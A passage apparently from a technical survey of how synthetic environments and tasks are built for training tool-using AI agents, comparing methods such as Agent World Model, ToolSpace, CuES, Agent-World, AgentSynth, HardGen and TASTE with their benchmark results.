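At these prices, money is hardly an obstacle. SemiAnalysis's figure for a commercial copy of a website was about $20,000. The defects in the last two rows are a more serious problem. Those figures come from Wang and colleagues, who had two language models review 100 sampled environments. They were comparing their own system with a competitor's, so the gap between the columns deserves some caution. But even by their own count, most of their environments had bugs, and about one task in eight was impossible to complete. The most common bugs were missing checks for unusual inputs.

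Wang and colleagues trained three models, and each failed every attempt at between 24% and 28% of the training tasks. They take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging. With so many blocked tasks in the set, the environment probably caused some of those failures.

Generated apps also hold little data. Agent World Model's databases have 129 records on average across about 18 tables, or about seven per table. An agent can often list every record, which wouldn't work in a shop with a million products. Song and colleagues list other differences from real systems, including the lack of slow responses, network trouble and realistic errors.

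Castellani and colleagues add that programs restrict what tools can do, since most generated apps only create, read, update and delete records. A language model can imitate almost anything someone can describe. Their Black Scholes Calculator is an odd example, though, because the formula takes only a few lines of code and a model may get the arithmetic wrong.

### Does the database make a better agent?

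In the closest thing to a controlled test, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the same tasks and tools twice, once with the generated software and once with GPT-5 simulating the tools. At all three model sizes, the models trained with software had higher overall scores on all three benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 39.0% of tasks after training with software and 31.4% after training with GPT-5.

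The advantage nearly disappears on the multi-turn part of BFCL, where consistency should matter. The software-trained models scored 38.0%, 45.0% and 51.9%, against 37.8%, 41.9% and 52.4% for the simulator-trained ones. So the experiment supports using software, but it doesn't show that better memory across steps explains the advantage.

Speed is a more certain benefit. Each training step involved 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns. A simulator might have to generate more than 20,000 replies per step, while a program returns each result almost instantly and at almost no cost.

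*BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on each kind of tool. The models' scores are percentages of tasks solved. VitaBench covers deliveries, restaurants and travel.

| Model | What answered in training | VitaBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No extra training | 11.4 | 41.9 | 30.0 |
| TOUCAN-7B | Real services | 2.8 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
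| Simulator-8B | Language model | 1.8 | 5.3 | 38.5 |
| AWM-8B | Generated software (Agent World Model) | 10.2 | 42.7 | 31.2 |
| EnvScaler-8B | Generated software | 15.8 | 50.2 | 32.9 |

This table doesn't show that real services make bad training tools, because Xu and colleagues trained older Qwen2.5 models. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored only 12.9% on BFCL multi-turn before training and 22.6% after. Simulator-8B comes from a method that expands a small set of recorded trajectories, which may explain why it does well on one benchmark and very poorly on the others. SimSAT's results on AppWorld show that training with simulated tools can work much better than it did for Simulator-8B.

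The bottom two rows are more surprising because EnvScaler-8B beats AWM-8B on all three benchmarks, even though Wang and colleagues' review found far more blocked tasks in EnvScaler than in AWM. EnvScaler-8B learned from a stronger model's trajectories before reinforcement learning, while AWM-8B had only reinforcement learning, so a good training method may be able to make up for many bugs.

### Using a different answer for each tool

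A builder can use different options for different tools. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Boss Zhipin's Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes a small model trained on such a mixture. The lab collected thousands of descriptions of real MCP tools and grouped the ones that work well together. For most groups, an AI agent gathered real data from the web, stored it in a local database and rebuilt the tools in Python.

Some tools don't suit this treatment. Web search results change every day, so the lab kept the live services for searching and reading the web and for accessing code repositories. Other tools depend on large software systems that would be hard to rebuild, so a language model makes up their replies. Only tools with no better option get made-up replies, but a task that uses one can still go wrong in the way the cancelled order did. The finished model did well on tool-use benchmarks, but it also had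 a new architecture and much other training, so we can't tell from its scores how much the mixture helped.

### Starting from real tool definitions

A database keeps a tool consistent with itself but doesn't make it realistic, an objection Dong and colleagues raised in November 2026. In most generated environments, a model invents the data and then writes tools to suit it. If it invents an orders table with a status column, it will probably write a function that takes an order number and sets the status to "cancelled". A real shop's interface might also require a reason code, reject cancellations once the parcel has shipped, and handle refunds through a separate call. An agent trained on the invented function learns habits that fail on the real interface.

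Agent World Model is especially open to this objection because its model writes only the tools its tasks require, while real interfaces also include many functions irrelevant to the task.

Dong and colleagues' remedy, ToolSpace, starts from real tools and from recordings of agents using them. They gathered more than 200,000 trajectories, many from TOUCAN. They accepted recordings from invented environments only where the tool's name and format matched a real tool. Simple rules then linked one call to the next if:

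- the second call used a value that the first had returned (69% of links),
- the second call read or changed something that the first had changed (25%), or
- the first call failed and the agent succeeded with a different tool (6%).

Each link has a weight, N_ij / N_i, where N_i is how often call i appears in the recordings and N_ij is how often call j directly follows it. To make a task, a program starts at one call and picks the next at random, favouring links with higher weights. It runs each call before picking the next, and if one fails, it goes back a step and tries another. A language model then turns the finished chain into an instruction that doesn't name the tools. Dong and colleagues keep the task only if the whole chain runs again from the start and passes its checks.

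ToolSpace invents a database only for the 181 services whose tools change something. For tools that read stored data, it rebuilds the starting state from recorded replies, and for tools such as web search, it replays the recorded replies. Chains of calls can span services, and trajectories with at least five calls average about 19 calls across 2.3 services.

Training on ToolSpace raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score over seven benchmarks from 23.0 to 41.0, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 43.2. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, improved from 44.6 to 56.6, level with Claude Opus 5. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the one trained on ToolSpace averaged 19.6, compared with 8.4 for EnvScaler and 7.8 for Agent World Model. Dong and colleagues also used the method to write harder versions of two benchmarks. On the harder version of AutomationBench, which tests work across business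 apps, seven leading models scored 11 to 38 points lower than on the original.

These scores show that ToolSpace as a whole produces useful training data, but not that real tool definitions are the reason. Its trajectories came from Kimi K3, a far stronger model than the Qwen3-30B that EnvScaler used, and its tasks are longer and span several services. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

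Dong and colleagues tested the links. When they replaced the recordings with a language model's guesses about which tools belong together, the 35-billion-parameter model's AutomationBench score fell from 45.8 to 37.8. Removing the links based on changed data lowered it to 36.5. These results are good evidence for using recordings to learn how tools combine. But every version used the same real tool definitions, so the comparison doesn't show how invented ones would have done.

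TOUCAN's recordings show AI agents carrying out tasks written by language models, so the links drawn from them reflect what agents do with made-up requests, which may differ from what people need done. And where a tool changes data, ToolSpace still has to invent the database behind it. For example, the definition of a cancel function may be real, including its reason code, but the rule for when a shipped parcel can be cancelled still has to be guessed.

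## Finding tasks in an environment that has none

Once a shop's tools and database work, language models can help find tasks for the agent in two ways. A model can write a request first and then look for a way to carry it out, or an agent can first try things in the shop and a model can then turn what worked into requests.

### Request first or exploration first

Writing the request first gives clear goals. The model reads the descriptions of an airline's tools and writes something a customer might want, such as "Move my Oslo flight to Friday and get me a window seat". But the model can't tell from the descriptions what is in the database. The airline may have no Friday flight to Oslo, or the customer may have no booking, and then no sequence of calls can complete the task. According to *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents often can't carry out tasks that a model derived from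 documentation, and checking such tasks by hand is expensive. Mai and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier web agents, whose instructions looked plausible but failed when something the task needed was missing.

A builder who can still change the data can fit it to the tasks, as Wang and colleagues did for Agent World Model. *CrossEnv* (2026) does this more carefully by planning the starting data and the solution's calls together. Any record the task needs must either be there at the start or come from an earlier call, and a record the agent is supposed to create must not exist yet. The pipeline runs the calls and, if they fail, revises the data and the plan. This doesn't work with live services, because the builder can't add a Friday flight to a real airline's schedule.

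Exploring first avoids the problem, since every task starts from calls that worked. Chen and colleagues did this with 373 real tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. A model starts from a topic, such as the cancer drug erlotinib, and takes up to six steps of tool calls. A second model call then writes a question that the results answer. This process runs three times, with each question guiding the next round of calls. Training on these tasks raised the average score of Qwen3-8B over nine benchmarks by 22 points, although some of that gain probably came from imitating the larger model that supplied the trajectories. The tasks end in an answer and don't change a database, so they are closer to research questions than to retail work.

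Exploration can produce tasks that are possible but pointless. An agent might log in to a music app, list the genres, open an artist's page and log out. Another agent could repeat these steps, but nobody would ask for them.

*OS-Helix* (2026), which makes tasks for agents that use desktop computers, combines the two orders. An agent first explores, and may only open things, click, scroll and stop. A model then writes an instruction that fits the files and menus the agent saw. The instruction can go beyond what the agent did, so the task is less likely to be pointless, but the pipeline still has to check that it is possible.

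### The five stages of CuES

CuES, a method from Mai and colleagues, starts with exploration but gives the explorer some guidance. It needs only a working environment and a description of it. In one example, set in AppWorld's imitation of Spotify, an agent logs in, lists the genres, filters the artists and follows some of them.

In the first stage, requirement confirmation, a model reads the description of the app and lists the things and actions in it, which for Spotify might include "genre", "artist" and "follow". Mai and colleagues call this list the concept pool. The model also writes a few principles about which kinds of action the explorer should try first. A builder who wants only tasks about playlists can say so here, or supply some example tasks, but CuES works without either.

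In the second stage, an agent explores. At each step it gets the principles, a few random concepts and the currently available actions. It might log in, list the genres, filter the artists by jazz and follow the ones it finds. A memory records which actions the agent has tried in each state, and the agent prefers new ones. On a later run, it might open a playlist after logging in instead of listing the genres again. Mai and colleagues ran 500 explorations of up to 30 steps each.

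The third stage, abstraction, turns steps into goals. A model reads 30 consecutive steps, each recorded as a state, an action and a result, and looks for stretches that amount to a task. Thirty steps contain 435 stretches of two or more steps, and most presumably don't begin and end where a task would. The stretch from logging in to following the artists makes sense as a task, so the model writes the goal "Follow the jazz artists on Spotify" and uses the actions as a guideline for reaching it. The model rates its confidence in each candidate from 0 to 1, and CuES drops those below 0.7. The model also sees the goals it has already written for that environment, so it can flag duplicates.

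The fourth stage is quality control. A second agent receives the goal and the guideline and tries to complete the task from scratch. A judge, also a language model, then decides whether the agent reached the goal and roughly followed the guideline. Only tasks with a perfect score pass. The Spotify task could fail here if the abstraction stage had left out the login.

In the last stage, a model rewrites the goals that passed by adding hints from the guideline, a few at a time. The first version with hints might tell the agent to start by listing the genres, and the next might also say how to filter the artists. CuES keeps every version, so a single discovery becomes several tasks, and a weak agent can learn from the easiest. But since rewriting only makes a task easier, the original goal is always the hardest version, and its difficulty depends on what the explorer happened to do in 30 steps.

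No code checks whether the agent followed the right artists. Mai and colleagues consider it too difficult for a model to judge a trajectory unaided, so they give the judge the guideline. That should help, but the judge might still reject an agent that reached the goal in a different way, or accept one that followed the wrong artist and got a convincing confirmation message.

### What CuES achieved and what it cost

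Mai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the generated tasks and tested it with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. For comparison, they tested models without this training, including the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | Qwen2.5-14B, trained with CuES | Qwen2.5-32B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 14.3% | 45.2% | 34.7% |
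| WebShop | 23.7% | 64.1% | 39.8% |
| BFCL multi-turn (base category) | 31.5% | 44.2% | 30.5% |

These gains are large, and a lenient judge can't explain them because the scores come from the benchmarks, not from CuES's judge. However, the model trained in the same apps that the tests use. A company training an agent for its own booking system would want that, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar tools. The comparison with untrained models also doesn't show whether training on CuES's tasks works as well as training on tasks written by people.

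Usable tasks took much more work to produce in some environments than in others. About 62% of candidates passed quality control on AppWorld, but only about 17% did on WebShop. Producing 1,000 tasks would therefore take about 1,600 candidates on AppWorld and 6,000 on WebShop, and CuES has to find, write up and re-attempt each candidate before accepting or rejecting it. Failures can also take more steps than successes, since CuES retries a failed candidate up to three times and allows 30 steps per attempt, while the average re-execution took just under eight steps in both environments. The difference in total work may therefore be larger than the difference in candidate counts.

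Many WebShop candidates failed even though all of them came from actions that had worked, probably because each page of a shopping site depends on the one before. The button that buys a shirt appears only after the agent has searched for the shirt and opened its page, so steps from the middle of a visit won't run from the home page. Most AppWorld functions, however, work at any time once the agent has logged in.

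The model's own confidence is not a reliable way to reduce re-execution. When Mai and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the pass rate rose to 67% on AppWorld but fell to 10% on WebShop.

Adding the concept pool raised the earlier pass rates from 62% to 66% and from 17% to 21%. On WebShop, it also made the tasks less repetitive but moved them further from the benchmark's own tasks, from 0.12 to 0.34 on Mai and colleagues' measure of distance. Whether that is bad depends on whether the builder trusts the benchmark's tasks to represent what shoppers want.

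### Walking a graph of tools

CuES depends on what its explorer comes across. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Renmin University and ByteDance, instead plans which tools a task should combine. It is unrelated to the similarly named Agent World Model by Wang and colleagues. Agent-World has 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, and an AI agent gathered the environments' data from the web.

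In each environment, a language model examines how the tools relate and gives every link between two of them a weight:

- 3 if the second tool can't run without the first one's output, as when looking up an order requires the number that creating it returned,
- 2 if the second tool can use the first one's output but could also get the value elsewhere,
- 1 if the tools have nothing to do with each other.

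The links of weight 1 keep the graph connected, so a walk never gets stuck. As in ToolSpace, a program then walks from tool to tool at random, favouring heavier links. It starts at a tool that doesn't depend on another tool's output. If the chances are proportional to the weights and a tool has one link of each kind, the program follows them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from heaviest to lightest.

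Next come the inputs. Where one tool's output suits the next, the program passes it along, and for unrelated tools it takes a value from the database. A language model then removes redundant calls and drafts a request that doesn't mention the tools. After running the chain, the model revises the request to fit the data that came back, and the results supply the correct answer. The request therefore comes after the calls, as in CuES, but no agent has to wander around first. (TASTE also samples sequences of tools, in its case to make tasks harder.)

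The tasks can only be as sensible as the links between tools. Agent-World's three weights describe how data passes between tools, so they miss some important dependencies. For example, a purchase may fail unless the agent has logged in, even though the purchase function takes no input from the login. *AgentSkiller* (2026) has a separate kind of link for such requirements, and another for habits, such as viewing an item before adding it to the cart. In both projects, the habits and dependencies are still guesses made without watching anyone use the tools. ToolSpace's links, which came from recordings, worked better than such guesses.

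### What a chain cannot express

A walk on a graph gives a fixed list of calls, and many ordinary requests don't fit one. Suppose a shop has three tools, which list a customer's orders, check an order's status and return an order. A customer asks, "Please send back everything that has already arrived." A program can express this in three lines:

```
for order in list_orders(customer):
    if get_status(order) == "delivered":
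        return_order(order)
```

If the customer has four orders and only the third has arrived, the program makes six calls: one to list the orders, four to check them and one to return the third. It makes seven calls if two have arrived and five if none have.

A chain can record the six calls from one run but not the rule that produced them. A model that sees only the chain might write "Check my four orders and return the third", which takes away the decision the agent was supposed to make. The three checks that led to nothing also look redundant, so the step that tidies the chain might delete them. If the builder changes the data so that only the second order has arrived, the chain still returns the third. Running the program again gives the right result for the new data, so one program can work with many starting databases.

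One of *Agent-World*'s examples is much like a real return. A customer wants to return several recent purchases. The agent looks up four orders, finds one that is eligible, asks which items to return and where to send the refund, and then returns three items.

Agent-World's second method uses programs for this reason. A language model reads the descriptions of the tools and data, writes a complicated request, and then writes a Python program that solves it with loops, conditions and calculations. If the program crashes, the model repairs it. Another generated script checks the agent's answer or the final database. With both methods, Agent-World keeps a task only if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts.

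Like other methods that write the request first, this one can produce a program that runs without errors but doesn't do what the customer asked. The data may also make the task trivial, as when nothing has arrived and the right response is to return nothing. To reduce both problems, *AgentOmnia* (2026) first prepares starting data complicated enough to make the task worthwhile, then writes the request and the program together. This produced 2,204 tasks with loops, branches and steps that depend on the current state.

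Agent-World's tasks seem to be good training material overall. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 34.0% to 72.8% on the shop tasks in τ²-Bench, from 18.0% to 50.9% on the telephone tasks, and from 35.4% to 44.5% on BFCL's multi-turn section. But the model first imitated 40,000 trajectories from a ByteDance model, and it trained on tasks from both methods, so we can't tell from the scores how much the loops and conditions contributed.

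### Looking for what the existing data lacks

A builder who already has some tasks may want to know which kinds are missing. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 34,772 trajectories that had passed its checks. In 40.9% of them, the agent made at most two decisions worth imitating. Only 10.0% included a good decision after a real error. This collection would give an agent in training many examples of simple lookups but few of recovering from errors.

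To find the gaps, Hu and colleagues describe each trajectory by its pattern of decisions, which they call a path. A path records, for example, whether a call reads data or makes a change that can't be undone, what came back, and whether an error preceded the next decision. It leaves out the names of the tools, so two shops with differently named functions can share a path. If a path p occurs n(p) times and the target is d, the shortfall is

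δ(p) = max(d − n(p), 0).

For the model with 8 billion parameters they set d at 3, so a path that occurs once is two short.

For each path that falls short, a model writes a request and a starting state that make the path necessary. If the missing pattern is finding information, the agent will need a value that it can get only from an earlier call. If the missing pattern is recovering from a failure, something fails and the tool's reply contains enough information for the agent to find another way. In other tasks, the agent has to make changes in the right order, because one change can block the next.

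In one of Hu and colleagues' training conversations, a customer wants to cancel two orders and change a third. The agent looks up the customer by email and gets "user not found", so it asks for a name and ZIP code and tries again. It checks that the first two orders are still pending, gets the customer's confirmation and cancels them. On the third order, it changes the address before the items. Another model they tested on a similar job changed the items first, and the shop then refused to change the address.

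A stronger model attempts each new task, and Hu and colleagues count only what happened. If the email lookup was supposed to fail but worked, the trajectory doesn't count as a recovery. Failed calls stay in the record so that the student model can see why the agent changed its approach, but the student doesn't learn to imitate them. Hu and colleagues also exclude decisions that rely on information the agent hadn't seen, such as a product number it never looked up.

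Adding the targeted tasks raised Qwen3-8B's average over three benchmarks from 69.1% to 72.6%. Its score rose from 51.0% to 58.6% on τ-bench and from 75.8% to 81.7% on τ²-Bench, but fell from 80.4% to 77.6% on BFCL. This is weak evidence that targeting helps, because each figure comes from a single run and one airline task in τ²-Bench can move the average by 0.56 points. The added tasks also changed the amount of training data, so more tasks of any kind might have helped.

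A second comparison kept the amount of data the same. Hu and colleagues selected 14,819 trajectories from the collection twice, once to cover as many paths as possible and once partly at random. An entirely random selection would leave out a path that occurs once with probability 1 − 14,819/34,772, or about 57%. The selection for coverage included 6,360 paths, with an average score of 70.6%, compared with 5,418 paths and 68.2% for the partly random one.

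That is weak evidence that variety in the paths matters. Most of the gain came on τ-bench, whose 50 airline test tasks were also used to build training conversations. On τ²-Bench, which has separate training and test tasks, the gain was only 1.7 points.

Repeating the same paths more often didn't help. When Hu and colleagues raised the target from two trajectories per path to four, the average score fell from 72.3% to 69.4%, even though the model had more training data.

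## Making a task harder

When tasks become too easy for an agent, a builder can make them harder by adding steps, leaving out information or setting traps. These changes all lower scores, but so would making a request incomprehensible. A lower score therefore doesn't show that a task has become more like real work.

### Adding steps

Agents that perform almost equally on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, and can't repair a mistake, completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time.

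The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which is doubtful. An agent that has handled three steps in a spreadsheet will probably handle the fourth, while a step that depends on something read 30 calls earlier may be harder than the same step on its own.

*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lengthens research questions in two ways. One is to deepen a question that takes one tool call, such as "Who directed *Interstellar*?" A search agent looks for a description that leads to the film's title, and a model replaces the title with that description. The question becomes "Who directed the science fiction film released on 7 November 2014?", and the agent answering it has to identify the film before it can look up the director. The pipeline can repeat this to add more steps.

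A model widens a question by merging it with another one. For example, a question about Apple's earnings per share for a quarter ($2.40) and one about its price-to-earnings ratio for the same period (39.65) become a single question with two answers. Neither answer depends on the other, so the agent has more to do but doesn't have to follow a longer chain of steps.

People checked 48 of the deepened questions and judged about 82% of the extensions valid. Shi and colleagues report agents' scores by type of document, not by number of steps, so it is less clear how much each extra step lowers success. Smolagents, an open-source agent, answered 51% of the questions about web pages but 22% of those about images, a difference that comes from having to read pictures and not from the number of steps.

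The *Interstellar* question is a puzzle, since anyone who knows the title would use it. But the same substitution is ordinary in a shop, where a customer who doesn't know the order number will ask about "the mug I bought last week", and the agent has to find the order first.

Builders who already have a graph of tools can lengthen tasks more directly. *AgentOmnia* follows one path through its graph as far as it goes before trying another, which yields long chains of tools. It has 43,851 standard tasks made from these chains and 2,004 harder ones with more complicated structures and starting data.

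### Joining easy subtasks

A generator that writes a long task in one go may not be able to solve it, which leaves the builder without a reference solution. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, avoid this by building long tasks from short ones that an agent has already completed. They work on a simulated Ubuntu desktop:

1. A model receives a description of an imaginary user and a screenshot, and proposes a simple task.
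2. An agent attempts it in at most ten steps, and another model checks the screenshots. If the agent completed only part of the task, a model rewrites the description to match what it did.
3. A model looks at the screen as the agent left it and proposes a follow-up. This repeats until there are six subtasks.
4. A model summarises the subtasks as one instruction. Summarising only the first gives a level 1 task, and summarising all six gives level 6.

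A level 3 task might require an agent to find a recipe on the web, put its ingredients in a spreadsheet and save a copy as a PDF. The agent that made the task dealt with these steps one at a time, but the agent being tested has to plan all three.

Xie and colleagues compared joining subtasks with asking a model for a long task directly. When they asked for hard tasks of 20 to 30 actions, their agent could complete only 11%, and GPT-5.1 solved 48% of those. When they joined six subtasks, 52% of attempts succeeded, and GPT-5.1 solved only 14% of the resulting tasks. The direct method loses most of its hard tasks because the generator can't solve them, so the remaining tasks are fairly easy.

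Agents in mid-2025 did badly at every level. OpenAI's o4-mini, without extra planning software, solved 18% of level 1 tasks and 4% of level 6 tasks. People solved 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks.

The fall from 18% to 4% doesn't fit the formula, although it looks like accumulating errors. If each of the six subtasks succeeded independently 18% of the time, the agent would complete all six with probability 0.18⁶, or about 0.00003. The measured rate is more than a thousand times higher. For the rate to fall from 18% to 4% over five extra subtasks, each addition has to preserve about 74% of the successes on average.

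The likely explanation is that failures cluster in certain tasks. A common failure was clicking in the wrong place, often repeatedly. If o4-mini can't click the right buttons in a program, it already fails at level 1, so adding subtasks in that program can't cause more failures. If it can click them, it has a decent chance of completing the next subtask too.

The 4% is also uncertain, because it represents only two tasks out of 50 and a language model judged whether they had succeeded. In a separate test, that model accepted 12% of attempts that Xie and colleagues had altered to contain a small error, such as a file saved in the wrong folder.

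GPT-5.1 did much better with Agent S3, software that helps a model plan and check its work. Its scores give a clearer picture of the levels:

| Level | Tasks solved | Expected if subtasks were independent (0.62ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |

The score falls by 42 points between levels 1 and 3, but by only six points, or three tasks, between levels 3 and 6. Each level adds one subtask, but not the same amount of difficulty. The generator may be partly responsible. When its agent fails at a proposed follow-up, the model that proposes follow-ups receives that result and suggests something simpler, so some chains probably continue with easy subtasks.

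Some of the difficulty resembles that of office work. A level 6 task averages about 45 steps, 3.3 applications and 4.3 switches between them. Reviewers judged 91% of 100 sampled tasks feasible and realistic. But a follow-up subtask only has to make sense given the previous subtasks and what is on the screen, so the six subtasks need not share a goal. For safety, the pipeline also avoids logins and sending email, which excludes much of ordinary office work.

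### When a long task fits in one script

The number of steps an agent takes can be a poor measure of how long a task has to be. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) studies command-line tasks and distinguishes a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations the task needs. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Renaming 500 files is a lot of work, but an agent can do it in one turn with a short script. Repairing a server may take only a few commands, but each error message determines the next command.

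Huang and colleagues estimated a task's depth as the lowest turn limit at which either of two models passed it. They tried limits from 1 to 80, telling the models each limit and stopping them when they reached it. Of 296 solved tasks from four synthetic sets, 94% needed no more than three turns. One of those sets, TMax, had a reported average of 16.3 turns per task, but the median depth of its solved tasks was one, because the models could typically write all the commands at the start without reading any output.

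People write shallow tasks too. In two sets that people wrote or reviewed, 10% of the solved tasks needed five or more turns, compared with 6% of the solved synthetic tasks. The method can't measure the depth of tasks that neither model solves. The main test model solved fewer than a third of the tasks in two of the synthetic sets, and the rest may well be deeper.

In the two human-made sets, pass rates were lower only for tasks with a lot of both work and depth. Adding 20 independent lookups to a request may therefore not make it much harder, at least if the agent can write code. A shop agent, for example, could check all of a customer's orders with one loop. It couldn't script a conversation the same way, because it has to wait for the customer to answer.

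Huang and colleagues then made 105 deeper tasks. A generating agent works in real software and carries out each part of a task before writing it down. Every part contains a step where the usual method fails, perhaps because of a default setting in that version of the software. The next part needs a result that the agent can get only by dealing with the failure. The tasks cost about $1.08 each. One model solved 54 of them, and 44 of those needed a limit of at least 40 turns.

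Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of attempts and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 17%. Their average pass rates for a single part were 88% and 74%, which compound to 47% and 16% over six parts. This match follows from how Huang and colleagues calculated the averages, so it doesn't confirm the formula for independent steps. They took the geometric mean of the pass rates for each part, counting only attempts that had passed the earlier parts. Multiplying those rates together gives the overall rate whether or not the parts are independent.

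The difficulty comes from the software, so a system administrator would recognise it. But an administrator can search online for an unfamiliar error, while these agents had no network connection and had to work it out by experiment.

### Hiding the links between steps

A short task can also be hard if the request doesn't reveal which steps are needed. *From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) describes HardGen, a pipeline that produces such requests.

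A program first builds a chain of calls leading to a tool that small models tend to get wrong. The chain calls each tool only after all the tools it depends on have run. A language model then reads the chain and describes an imaginary tool that would do the whole job in one call. Another model writes a request that the imaginary tool could fulfill. The agent receives the request and the original tools, but not the imaginary one.

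Suppose the chain finds a customer by email, lists the orders, checks which have arrived and refunds the latest delivery. The imaginary tool might be called "refund latest delivery", and the request might be "I want my money back for the last thing that came." This request leaves out listing the orders and checking their status, steps that a model would be more likely to spell out if it wrote the request directly from the chain.

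The hidden links make the tasks much harder. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which generates the training data, produced the right calls within three attempts 89% of the time when it had the imaginary tool's description as a hint. Without the description, none of three similar models reached 32%. The chains average only 3.2 calls, so length can't be the main difficulty.

But part of that gap may come from models having to guess which calls are expected. HardGen counts a call as correct only if it matches the original chain, so a model that issued the same refund in a different way would fail. The description helps partly by revealing which way the original chain used.

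Hao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the difficulty of paired requests, one written with an imaginary tool and one without. When Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote the requests, GPT-4o rated the one with the imaginary tool harder in 223 of 400 pairs (56%), only slightly above chance. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, it did so in 69% of pairs. The method seems to need a strong model to write the requests, but the published training set was generated with the weaker Qwen model.

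That set was still useful. Qwen3-4B scored 63.1% on the multi-turn part of BFCL after reinforcement learning with the hard requests and 54.4% without them. A small Llama model scored 40.1% with them and 32.2% without.

People rarely list the steps they want an agent to take, so requests with hidden links between steps are more natural than the long instructions many generators write. Whether anyone would make such a request still depends on how sensibly the tools in the chain fit together.

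### Leaving out details

A builder can also keep a task as it is and make the request vaguer. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 104 tasks that use 28 live MCP services with 250 tools. OpenAI's o4-mini looked for tools whose outputs could feed into other tools and wrote a detailed task for each combination. A filter kept tasks that scored at least 9 out of 10 for solvability and 5 out of 10 for usefulness. The model then rewrote each remaining task as a conversational request without tool names or steps. It kept the numbers each task needs, because an agent can't, for example, convert a measurement it hasn't been given.

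One request asks for a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The agent has to choose the three closest suitable parks, plan each day and warn of any day with more than a 50% chance of rain. It must also find campsites, visitor centre hours, driving directions and hotels within about 20 kilometres. The request is very specific, but it doesn't mention the map, weather and park services the agent needs.

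The wording of the tasks shows signs that they were generated. The hiker wants "no hand-wavy guesses", and a medical researcher in another task insists on concrete evidence for a team. These lines also read like instructions for an examiner, although real users sometimes ask for sources.

GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.749 out of 1, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, 0.428. These scores are for the vague requests only, so they don't show how much the vagueness lowers scores. They may also be unfairly low. The language model that judges the answers is given the original detailed task, so if the rewrite dropped a requirement, an agent may lose points for missing something it was never told.

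*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* cuts a task down to a minimal request and gives the remaining details to a simulated user, so the agent has to ask for them. Its grading also covers forbidden actions. For a return, the request might be only "I want to send something back", and a forbidden action might be issuing the refund before the customer has confirmed the item. An agent that guesses the details can therefore fail even if it guesses right. This setup is closer to customer service than BFCL's fixed script is.

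In Calendar Gym, a test environment for agents that manage calendars, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when requests gave explicit calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when requests described the calendars in words. This difficulty is realistic because hardly anyone knows a calendar's identifier, and an agent that needs one will fail with most of its users. The 90% success rate reflects how well agents fill in a form more than how well they would manage someone's calendar.

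### Making τ²-Bench hard again

By 2026, some agents solved most of τ²-Bench's airline, shop and telephone tasks. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a harder replacement, τᶜ-Bench, from the same tools and rules. Their method, TASTE, produced 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 114 telephone tasks, as many of each as in the original.

TASTE chooses a sequence of tools first and then looks for a story that fits it. People usually write tasks by starting with a story about a customer, but they tend to return to the same few jobs. The reference solutions to the 50 original airline tasks contain only 30 different sequences of calls.

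**Sampling sequences.** A simple statistical model chooses each tool according to the two before it. It has two tables of counts. C⁺ records which tools follow which pairs in plausible sequences, and C⁻ does the same for implausible ones. For a pair of tools c and a possible next tool t, each table gives a score:

S±(t | c) = (C±(c, t) + 0.1) / (Σ C±(c, t′) + 0.1 × number of tools),

where the sum runs over all tools t′. The chance of choosing t is proportional to (S⁺ / S⁻)ᵀ, and a higher exponent T makes the model favour its best options more strongly. The 0.1 keeps a tool that has never appeared from having a score of exactly zero.

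Suppose the last two calls looked up a reservation and cancelled it. Sending a compensation certificate has come next six times in plausible sequences and once in implausible ones. Changing the cancelled flight has come next eight times, all in implausible sequences. If both tables have the same total for this pair of calls and T is 1, the certificate is about 450 times as likely to come next as the flight change, since (6.1/1.1) / (0.1/8.1) ≈ 450.

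The counts start from the original tasks. The model then makes 3,000 attempts at new sequences, and Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each new one could come from a realistic conversation. If Gemini rejects a sequence, it also marks the calls that caused the problem, and only combinations ending in those calls go into C⁻. Gemini accepted 86.7% of the airline sequences the model produced after training, compared with 6.7% when a program picked tools at random. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the 86.7% measures agreement with Gemini more than realism.

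Asking a language model directly for sequences gave less variety than TASTE. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE. For this comparison, they didn't check how many sequences in each set were plausible.

To select tasks, TASTE samples 2,000 sequences for each setting and sorts them into as many groups as it needs tasks. The distance between two sequences is the sum of the weighted edits that turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights adds only 0.33, because the tools do similar jobs, while replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it adds 1. The most central sequence in each group becomes a task.

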